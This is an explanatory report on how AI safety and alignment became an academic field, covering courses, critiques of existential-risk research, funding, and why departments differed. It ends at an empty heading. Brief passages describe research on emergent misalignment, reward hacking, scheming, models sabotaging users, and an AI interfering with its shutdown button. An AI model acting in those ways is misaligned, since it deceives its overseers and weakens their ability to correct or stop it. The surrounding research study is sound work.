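Stanford's undergraduate course CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, covers reward functions, attacks on AI systems, interpretability, and how people might supervise an AI more capable than they are (Stanford, 2024). The readings are mainly technical papers, with advice for students who have never read one. For the final project, students could run an experiment, review the literature or recommend a policy.

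Toronto has at least two courses. Roger Grosse teaches AI alignment, and in autumn 2026 Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching a graduate course with up to 60 places at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre. Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) lists the weekly topics, many of which the centres also worked on. They include linear probes (week 5), formal verification (week 9), and corrigibility and the reasons a machine might seek power (week 10). Students are graded on a research project that is meant to contribute something new.

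Liokumovich suggests Hendrycks's textbook but none of the six popular books. He also links to lecture notes by Grosse, Lionel Levine at Cornell and Boaz Barak at Harvard. A professor starting a course can now borrow a good deal from existing ones.

### Harvard's course in 2025

Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. About 65 enrolled.

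Barak explained in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that applicants first had to reproduce a variant of a published experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a chatbot on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Owain Evans, formerly of FHI, led the original research. During the course, students reproduced one of five other papers, adding a change of their own, then wrote a five-to-ten-page paper and presented a poster.

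Rinberg argues that universities are well placed to do this kind of checking. In his view, many AI safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and academics can find out when the thing stops working. Reproductions of papers are also relatively easy to mark, because teaching staff know what the result should look like.

The reading list for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) includes research from the centres but none of the six popular books. Barak listed seven works for the week on deception and reward hacking (earning a reward in ways its designer didn't intend), including CHAI's paper on treating a reward function as evidence, the test of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues built at FHI, and the goal misgeneralisation paper from David Krueger's group in Cambridge. Neel Nanda, a former CHAI intern, gave a guest lecture on interpretability.

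AI companies had a much larger presence. Of the ten guest lecturers named in the syllabus, four came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Barak also works part-time at OpenAI, which he disclosed in the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he wrote that he was trying to invite a range of speakers but found it easier to get people from OpenAI.

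In the official evaluation published by Harvard (2025), 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, and many praised the speakers. One student complained that the course treated the industry's work on safety "as gospel", left too little time to question the guests, and discouraged controversial discussion by putting nearly every class on YouTube. No other student put it that strongly, but Rinberg found a fairly widespread wish for more critical discussion in a separate survey.

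It would be hard to teach a course on current AI without people from AI companies, since they know most about how the best models work. But students may assume that the safety problems the companies are working on are the important ones. Russell and Norvig help counter this in their first chapter, where they question the basic design that the companies start from.

Rinberg spent so much time on the course that he doubts it would have gone well without similarly committed staff. He also thinks it would have been less successful with undergraduates. Barak reimbursed groups for computing costs, up to about $500 for a final project, although most spent much less.

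### Courses that students started

Students were organising their own courses well before most of these existed. The best known began around 2021 with an effective altruism group in Cambridge, using a curriculum by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was then studying there. Participants read articles and papers each week and discussed them in small groups with a facilitator. The format needed no professor, laboratory or university approval, so other groups could copy it easily. The organisers later founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs online courses on alignment and governance.

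A student group at MIT still uses the name and much of the format. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group on AI progress, the evidence for misalignment, technical approaches to safety, and policy. It sets no work outside the weekly meetings, so it is easy to join alongside a degree but doesn't teach participants to run experiments. The Center for AI Safety offers a more demanding online alternative, which the directory *Self-study* lists as a PhD-level survey of technical safety.

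These courses reached people whose universities offered nothing, and could change quickly as the research did. But a facilitator may know only slightly more than the participants, and people who already worry about AI are the most likely to sign up, so a group can easily agree too soon. A course taken for credit is more likely to attract sceptics. One Harvard student who said they were not especially scared of AI still praised the course as an introduction to several points of view.

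Private donors are helping to bring the subject into ordinary teaching. In *Course Development Grants*, Open Philanthropy invited professors to apply for money to develop new courses, with a preference for those likely to attract many students. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, was still offering to fund courses and seminars in March 2026, according to CSDE's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026). One of its grantmakers responded to Rinberg's account by inviting other universities to copy the Harvard course and offering possible help with administrative costs.

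### Counting the courses

There is no reliable count of AI safety courses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the data on AI education in general as "fragmented and lagging".

Muzny and colleagues came closest to a census by collecting the requirements of undergraduate AI programmes at 569 American institutions, which produce 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors. Over a third of the majors they could analyse required a course on AI ethics, compared with just under a quarter of the minors.

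Those figures don't measure how much alignment is taught. Muzny and colleagues have a category for responsible or ethical AI but none for safety, and an ethics course might spend a whole semester on privacy and bias without discussing how to shut down an AI system. The researchers also left electives outside AI programmes for later research. Harvard's was a graduate course that most students took as an elective, so a count of undergraduate requirements would miss it.

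Many departments may not have the staff for a safety course. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) cites a preliminary survey of computing departments for 2023–24. Only 34 per cent of respondents had offered more than two different undergraduate AI courses, including courses in machine learning and robotics. A department with two AI courses would probably want a third on language or vision before one on alignment.

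Tan and colleagues say that their comparison is illustrative, so the number of courses in it means little. The comparison also shows how hard it is to judge a course from its description. They write that a Princeton seminar includes coding projects that reproduce or extend safety papers, but they rate its technical practice as "limited" in their table.

Collecting syllabuses on a large scale would only partly show what students read. Open Syllabus' *About OS* estimates that about half the syllabuses in its archive include assigned readings, and a syllabus that assigns Russell and Norvig may not list the chapters.

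Language models could search the documents much faster than people, but their results need checking. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a model to find trends in a collection of syllabuses, and the model reported more syllabuses than it had been given. Newer models are probably better at this, but it is still sensible to verify the counts by hand, as the researchers did.

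## Disputes over the academic standing of existential-risk research

Some universities now teach alignment for credit, but critics still dispute whether existential-risk research is sound scholarship. They object that its claims are hard to test, that it depends on a few like-minded donors, that it grew out of eugenics and transhumanism, and that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. By 2026 the objection about donors has held up best, while experiments have weakened the simplest version of the objection about distraction. Researchers can now test many claims about alignment, but still not estimates of the chance of extinction.

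Some critics question the study of global catastrophes in general, while others question the people who work on AI safety or the companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities. A reply that answers criticism of a paper on neural networks may not answer criticism of a forecast of human extinction.

### Vague definitions and uncertain estimates

The most detailed critique of the field's methods came from inside the centres, from Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose.

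Cremer and Kemp trace the field's problems to a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. Transhumanism is the view that it is valuable for people to become something more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should seek the greatest total well-being, which can mean creating as many happy people as possible. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do now. Cremer and Kemp find much of this approach in *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *The Precipice*, though not every author accepts all of it.

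Cremer and Kemp's best argument is about definitions. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Ord refers more broadly to the loss of humanity's "potential". He wants people to make the world safe first and then reflect at length on what that potential is, but they already need some idea of it to recognise what threatens it. Cremer and Kemp accept that extinction is an easier case, because nearly everyone wants to avoid it.

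They also complain that nobody has said how large or how permanent a loss must be to count, so two careful researchers could assess the same risk and disagree about whether it was existential. They add that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which they consider questionable evidence. Their remedy is to study the chances of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having. This seems right, and the field would lose little by it, since researchers can work out how a pandemic might spread without settling the ethics of the distant future.

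One reply on method predates the critique. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability assumes the argument behind it is sound. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument is flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the original figure. (These numbers are invented, but Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case.)

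The argument behind a calculation may be wrong, which is a good reason not to dismiss a catastrophe just because somebody has calculated a tiny probability for it. This doesn't supply a better estimate, because the chance of disaster if the argument fails is usually a guess. Ord could use the fossil record to estimate the risk from natural hazards, but there is no such record for AI.

### What conferences publish

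Claims about how AI systems behave are easier to test than they were when Bostrom wrote his paperclip thought experiment, because other researchers can now repeat an experiment on a chatbot, as students at Harvard did.

The amount of published work has also grown quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven cover machine learning and language, and three cover AI ethics.

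| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not general work on reliability. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition and counts over 2,000 papers in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. The 2025 total is about 12 per cent of all papers at the leading conferences it covers. The size of the field depends heavily on the definition, but it has grown fast under both.

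About 97 per cent of Silva's safety papers appeared at the machine-learning and language conferences, which were not set up to promote the subject. This is good evidence that other computer scientists accept alignment as a research topic, but much weaker evidence that they accept research on catastrophe. Three topics account for 72 per cent of the papers: interpretability, training models to behave as intended, and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about deceptive models, controlling untrustworthy ones, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

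That figure is probably too low, because Silva gave each paper one main topic and read only its title and abstract. For example, a study of how to detect lying inside a network might well count as interpretability. Even so, accepting a paper on linear probes does not mean that a reviewer endorses Ord's one-in-ten estimate.

Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers used automated measurements, but only 0.8 per cent drew on evidence from deployed systems. The field has therefore moved from thought experiments to measuring behaviour, though mostly in tests.

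Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a team that compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with research from 50 years earlier on language in apes. The team worried that a small group of like-minded researchers who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into odd behaviour. They took the danger seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it.

### A few donors and a close community

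In a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining that she and Kemp had ever written. They published the 28th version, after more than 20 people had reviewed it. They had sought out about half of those reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. According to Cremer, some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend major donors. They said privately that researchers who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether they were right.

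Several funders responded under the post. One wrote that anyone who had given such a warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of another fund offered to pay for critiques. Other readers thought the paper covered too many subjects and often made claims without arguing for them. The criticism of its breadth is fair, but it doesn't refute the paper's argument about definitions.

There is no evidence here that a donor punished Cremer or Kemp. Kemp was still at CSER in March 2023, when he contributed to Beard, Cooke and colleagues' *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023), an exercise in imagining different directions for the field. Cremer and Kemp (2024) also published their critique as a chapter in an anthology on global risk. But people who depend on one donor may censor themselves without being threatened. Cremer reports that many people privately thanked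 the two for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves. A donor's assurances after publication can't show how many critics had already decided to keep quiet.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the wider community's activities in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists these as forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through career advice and web forums. Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and learns about safety from the same community's forums.

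AI safety students, like physics students, join a community and read what it publishes, but it is less usual for so few donors to pay for several stages of a career. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205m into work on advanced AI since January 2024, Transformer reports, and a tight circle of similar donors funds many of the programmes that train new researchers. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

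Some of the community's forums are also hard for outsiders to join. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. People who defend publishing there usually cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing better models. David Krueger, who built the Cambridge engineering group, heard less persuasive reasons from researchers outside universities. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or did not know how to write a machine-learning paper.

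The growth in conference papers answers part of this charge, because reviewers outside the community now judge much of the work. Those reviewers can reject a bad interpretability paper, but they see only funded research, so they can't tell whether a better idea went unfunded.

### The charge of eugenics

The harshest criticism comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, who found Bostrom's 1996 email. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. They also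 claim that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building it, and that these people use the language of safety to escape accountability.

Parts of the history are plausible. Bostrom has identified as a transhumanist, and FHI's first main subject was human enhancement. But the label covers people who disagree on many things. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist, and the writer Ozy Brennan objected that Gebru and Torres treat separate movements as one and take philosophers' thought experiments out of context.

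An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true. For example, whether a machine has a reason to disable its off switch depends on its goals and abilities. Values matter more when they affect a definition, so Cremer and Kemp's version of the charge is stronger. They showed how transhumanist assumptions could change which futures count as catastrophes, and Cremer wrote that they both agreed with parts of transhumanism.

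Silva looked for signs of the problem in published research. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Some of that gap exists because Silva classed most research on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also checked the words researchers used. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety problem.

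These figures show a real gap, but they can't show that eugenics caused the omission. In one example of the gap, researchers found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, can harm speakers of African American English, yet the papers about that harm appeared as ethics research.

### Distraction from present harms

When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone was extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Remarks like this lead critics to fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming. The editors of *Nature* made a similar complaint that year, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, who co-founded CSER, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before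 anyone can safely ignore it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about problems such as bias and job losses than about extinction.

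Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also doubt that talk of extinction engages the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI. If they are right, campaigners such as Tegmark have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

However, a headline experiment can't show what happens to laws or research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as still open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the charge into two steps: talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that investment then draws attention away from present harms. The first step is doubtful, since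 the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply.

Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a rise from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of all accepted papers. Safety overtook ethics without shrinking it overall, although ethics' share fell to 4.2 per cent at the machine-learning and language conferences. Nobody knows how much faster ethics research would have grown if safety had attracted less money and talent.

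The charge is stronger against AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers would make a company act. Silva reports that most have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination, so a company can include both kinds of harm.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country that can't agree on basic facts might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly.

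### How far the two sides work together

AI safety and ethics researchers still tend to write papers with others in their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

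The two fields are less separate than those figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classified papers partly by keywords, and by that measure 51 per cent of the researchers with at least two papers had published in both fields. The fields also share technical problems, such as how to explain a model's decisions and how people should supervise it.

Some prominent people from both sides now contribute to the same documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Stuart Russell as a contributor, along with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have criticised predictions of imminent superintelligence, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist. The report covers social harms as well as misuse and malfunctions. Its contributors may not agree about extinction, but sceptics have helped to write one of the field's main reference works.

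In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They note that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. It would also make safety research of most of the 4,226 papers that Silva classified as ethics.

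## Why alignment research grew in some departments and not others

Technical alignment research grew best where a professor with a secure post could supervise doctoral students and publish at AI conferences that colleagues respected. Stuart Russell could do this in Berkeley's computer science department, and Max Tegmark could do it at MIT. FHI had plenty of ideas and eventually money, but it was part of a philosophy faculty that placed little value on AI conference papers and found it hard to hire the people who wrote them. At Cambridge, most technical alignment work happened outside both centres.

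### What counts as a good paper

Niel Bowerman told Ough that FHI valued useful ideas, while its faculty valued well-cited papers. A researcher who spent a year on a policy report, or on why a robot might avoid being switched off, could do well by FHI's standards and have nothing the faculty would count. Ough thinks this mismatch grew once FHI began to attract money with fewer conditions, because academic grants had pushed its researchers towards the kind of paper the faculty recognised.

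The mismatch was much smaller at Berkeley. CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and its members publish where other AI researchers do. In his *Progress Report* (2023), Russell lists 12 of his own papers from about a year. Eight were conference papers, five of them at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He files them all under "Journal Articles", which suggests that the distinction between journal and conference papers matters little in computer science.

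One of the five papers described the attack on superhuman Go programs. A reviewer who thought it silly to worry about human extinction could still accept that paper, because beating such a program is an interesting result in itself. But a philosopher who rejected the premises about future machines in Bostrom's early AI papers had little reason to value the rest of them.

### Hiring and supervising

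According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines. This was a serious obstacle for an institute that wanted to do computer science. FHI could hire junior technical researchers on short contracts, but it couldn't easily give them a senior colleague in their own field.

Some researchers did get past this barrier. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy lists Vincent Conitzer as a professor of computer science and philosophy, and as head of technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He has also written a paper with Russell. But Conitzer already had a distinguished career in computer science, which made him much easier to defend as a candidate than the unconventional people FHI often wanted. Carnegie Mellon has a similar arrangement for Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who belongs to both its philosophy department and a department that studies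 software and society. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics, a subject that suits someone with a post in both disciplines.

Doctoral students made a bigger difference. FHI could pay students in Oxford's other departments but couldn't admit them to a computer science degree or examine them. Russell could supervise a student for five years and help them publish at the conferences where future employers would look. A professor with five students, each taking five years, produces one new researcher a year without asking the university for new posts, whereas FHI needed the faculty's agreement for every contract.

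### Outside money and teaching

In Sandberg's experience, academic funders like research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. FHI started with none of these, so it relied on donors with unusual interests, and its host had little practice dealing with them. As far as Sandberg knows, FHI's agreement with the insurer Amlin was the first collaboration between Oxford's philosophy department and industry.

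Computer science departments routinely handle outside grants. Russell already had funding from a military research agency, a charity and a non-profit when Open Philanthropy launched CHAI. Even in a sympathetic department, CHAI still had to follow the university's rules, and it needed the non-profit BERI to hire engineers quickly.

Alignment also fits into what Berkeley's department teaches, so Russell could put assistance games in an AI textbook and an AI course. FHI had no teaching duties, so the faculty could close the institute without cancelling any undergraduate lectures.

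Tegmark's group fits this explanation poorly. Its research on how a language model represents the days of the week has little to do with what physics students must learn. Tegmark could change subject because he had already earned a professorship as a cosmologist. Closeness to teaching may therefore matter more to a centre with temporary funding than to an established professor.

### Five groups, five explanations

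The table sets out the main explanations for the five groups. "Technical" here means work in mathematics or computing, including experiments on AI systems.

| Group | Money | Senior champion and field | Technical doctoral students | Results suited to AI conferences | Nearest leading AI company | Technical alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | Plentiful from 2018 | Bostrom, philosophy | A few, in other departments | Some | Google DeepMind, London | Some |
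| CHAI, Berkeley | Plentiful | Russell, computer science | Many | Most | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | A great deal |
| CSER, Cambridge | Modest and insecure | Rees, astronomy; Price, philosophy | Few | Few | Google DeepMind, London | Little |
| CFI, Cambridge | £10m over ten years, shared with three universities | Price, philosophy | Few | Some, mainly on testing abilities | Google DeepMind, London | Little |
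| Tegmark's group, MIT | Several smaller grants | Tegmark, physics | Four | Most | None of those three nearby | A great deal for its size |

Money is the weakest explanation for the difference. CFI had the longest guaranteed funding and did little technical alignment work, while Tegmark's group had no founding grant and did a lot. FHI couldn't spend the money it had. Money affects how large a group can grow, and CHAI could not have trained so many students without it, but it doesn't determine what a group studies.

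Nearness to AI companies explains the difference little better. Oxford and Cambridge are both about an hour by train from Google DeepMind. FHI's joint work with the company shows that being close could be useful, but Cambridge's centres went in another direction. MIT is on the opposite side of the country from OpenAI and Anthropic. Being close also makes it easier for a company to hire a centre's best people.

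FHI's papers at AI conferences suggest that suitable results are not enough either. *Safely Interruptible Agents* would have counted for a lot in a computer science department. Growth seems to depend on whether the host values the conferences where a group can publish.

The presence of a respected champion only partly explains where alignment research grew. Few academics in Britain had more prestige than Rees, but his standing in astronomy did not equip him to supervise a thesis on machine learning. Zoubin Ghahramani, the only machine-learning researcher among CFI's first leaders, became chief scientist at Uber within months of the centre's opening.

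That leaves the combination of a senior scientist and technical doctoral students, which Berkeley and MIT had and the other groups mostly lacked. The table can't be used to separate their effects, because the two always occur together. The closest to a test case is David Krueger's group in Cambridge's engineering department, which had doctoral students but was led by an assistant professor. It produced well-known research within three years, and then Krueger left for Montreal. Doctoral students may be enough to start a group, and a senior leader may help keep it in place, though tenured professors also move.

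Alignment research can also grow without a centre, as it did at MIT. Tegmark worked without one, and so did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who left Berkeley to start a research group in MIT's computer science department.

### What became of the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did not have the same trouble as FHI, although it belonged to the same Oxford philosophy faculty, had some of the same funders and later worked in the same building. This suggests that philosophy faculties are not simply bad hosts for this subject. Founded in 2018, GPI studied how people could do the most good, which included questions about the distant future, human extinction and AI.

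The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) presented itself very differently from FHI. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor, and it concentrated on philosophy, economics and later psychology. Ough calls it less "zany" than FHI and "more academically legible". GPI lists papers in many of philosophy's most respected journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. It also ran a programme for young economists, who went on to universities such as Chicago, MIT and Stanford.

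This approach seems to have worked for some years. A former FHI employee, writing as jtm on an online forum, reported that GPI was still recruiting long after the university had stopped FHI from doing so. Another participant suggested that an outside foundation was helping GPI bypass the faculty, but jtm believed that most or all of GPI's staff were ordinary university employees. If so, the faculty could employ people who worked on the distant future, and the obstacle at FHI was something more specific.

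The economist Eva Vivalt took over from Greaves as director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2022. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credited Greaves with creating a community of academic philosophers and economists interested in these questions. Greaves had a permanent post in GPI's host faculty, but Vivalt was on leave from a permanent job at the University of Toronto. Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales became acting director.

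GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. GPI's website gives no reason. Funding had tightened by the time Vivalt resigned, but there is no public evidence that this caused the closure or that the faculty forced it.

GPI closed after FHI but ran for only seven years, compared with FHI's 19. Its history is good evidence that a philosophy faculty can tolerate research on the future if the researchers publish in the usual journals and get on with its members, but not that this makes an institute permanent. A centre on fixed-term funding can meet every academic standard and still close when its director leaves, its donors lose interest or its researchers find other work.

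### Philosophers who work on alignment now

The best-known alignment group to grow up in a philosophy department is the MINT Lab (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory), which Seth Lazar built at the Australian National University in Canberra. Lazar made his name in the ethics of war and headed the university's philosophy school from 2017 to 2019, before starting the lab. Excluding visitors, the lab lists 13 people, 11 of them with a background in philosophy. It also has a research engineer, and six of its ten visitors have a background in computer science.

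Much of the lab's technical work tests whether a language model can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Researchers usually give a model a ready-made dilemma and check its verdict. Lazar and his colleagues object that a model could pass by repeating common opinions, and that the dilemma's writer has already picked out the facts that matter. Their alternative also tests whether the model notices the morally relevant details, reasons well from them and recognises when it needs more information. A model can fail their test despite giving the right answer if it answered confidently when it should have asked a question.

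The lab earned both kinds of credit that Bowerman described. Lazar published on AI in *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and the lab's papers also appeared at ICML and in the alignment track of another large AI conference. MINT Lab's profile *Seth Lazar* lists projects funded by the Australian Research Council, Google, OpenAI and an insurance company. Canberra's philosophy school could evidently accommodate the kind of funding that was so new at Oxford.

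Lazar fits the explanation about champions well, because he had standing in philosophy, his host department's discipline, before he changed subject. But he has now left ANU. Leiter Reports' *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy* (2026) announced in June that he would start at Johns Hopkins that autumn, although the lab's website dates its move to January 2025. His new employer is a policy school in Washington, where work on AI and democracy may be more central than it was in a philosophy department.

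Philosophers in general have better prospects in AI than they did when FHI opened. Daily Nous' *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* (2026) reports that the share of academic jobs on a leading philosophy site that mentioned AI or a related term rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. In a comment in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers*, a reader points out that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer jobs overall, not more jobs in AI. The count also includes any job that mentions the subject, so many of the posts may involve teaching AI ethics rather than research on alignment.

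Some of the work has taken place outside departments. The non-profit Center for AI Safety paid philosophers to spend part of 2023 clarifying the field's concepts. According to its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the fellows produced eighteen original works.

AI companies now compete for philosophers as well as computer scientists. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* lists Bales and Kasirzadeh at Google DeepMind and reports that Harvey Lederman is joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Other philosophers worry about what these ties will do to their discipline. Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* describes an open letter with over 150 signatures that asks philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their links to the industry.

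### Computer scientists without a famous book next door

Several computer science departments took up alignment even though none of their members had written one of the six books. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, had built a large AI institute in Montreal before he made safety his main concern in 2023. He did so because of the speed of recent progress, and ChatGPT in particular.

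Bengio's colleagues already knew that he understood AI, and he had students and money. But he chose to do his most ambitious safety work outside a university department. In 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop an AI that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

Sam Bowman, a language researcher with posts in linguistics, data science and computer science, started an alignment group at New York University in 2022. One of the group's main questions was how people could supervise an AI that knew more than they did. To study it, members and their collaborators wrote 448 very hard science questions. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant subject got about 65 per cent right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even with half an hour and full access to the internet. Researchers can use this gap to test whether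 an AI adviser helps people reach the truth or merely persuades them.

Other AI researchers soon used the questions to measure what new models could do, a use that had little to do with safety. Like the Go paper at Berkeley, the work had the advantage of being useful to people who did not share its authors' worries. Bowman soon went on leave to Anthropic.

At Toronto, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud were established machine-learning professors before they turned to alignment. Grosse worked with Anthropic on a method for estimating which training examples had most influenced a language model's answer, and applied it with them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, far more than a university group could normally train. Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models could sabotage their users, and then returned to Toronto.

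These departments weaken the idea that alignment research needed a popular book or a centre built around its author. They support the explanation about established scientists with doctoral students, and suggest that timing, which the table leaves out, also mattered. Bengio, Bowman and the Toronto professors all turned to alignment after language models had become good enough to experiment on, when machine-learning researchers could work on it without changing methods. In 2005 there were no comparable models to test. Canada had also put large sums of public money into AI research in Montreal and Toronto, so both cities had plenty of doctoral students before alignment became popular.

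### What philosophy departments did better

Philosophers started much earlier. FHI opened 11 years before CHAI, and Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. A computer science department would have had trouble rewarding that work, because there was no system to run it on and no earlier result to beat. Sandberg thinks an institute should work on important subjects before they become fashionable, and in this case that happened in a philosophy faculty.

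Philosophers are also trained to look for options that a standard theory rules out, as Elliott Thornley's work at GPI on the shutdown problem shows. Suppose an AI values being shut down today at 3 and being shut down tomorrow at 5. It will give up anything worth less than 2 to keep its shutdown button unpressed for a day. Armstrong proposed making the two values equal, but if something later makes one outcome even slightly better, the AI again has a reason to interfere with the button.

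Thornley questions whether the AI needs to rank the two outcomes at all. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and an extra £100 a year for the lawyer may not change that. If the two careers were exactly equal in value to them, the extra £100 would make them prefer law. Thornley proposes building AI systems that lack a preference between shorter and longer runs in the same way. The AI would still prefer good work to bad work when both took the same time, so it would be useful, but it would have no reason to give anything up to make its shutdown come earlier or later.

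He and his colleagues then trained simple programs to move around small grids in this way. The programs learned to collect rewards efficiently while choosing more or less at random between short and long runs. They are much simpler than modern AI agents, and training might not produce the same gap in a system that makes complicated plans. Still, the idea began as a philosophical argument about preferences and has now been tested in an experiment, unlike most proposed solutions to the shutdown problem.

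Philosophy departments also produced critics. GPI's list of 13 philosophical works on risks from AI includes David Thorstad's arguments that runaway self-improvement is unlikely and that theorems about power-seeking machines prove less than people think. Greaves argued for giving great weight to the distant future, while Thorstad argued in other papers that this reasoning applies much more narrowly than it seems to. A centre whose funders want to reduce a risk has an incentive to employ people who believe in it, so GPI deserves credit for employing a prominent sceptic.

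### How little five cases can prove

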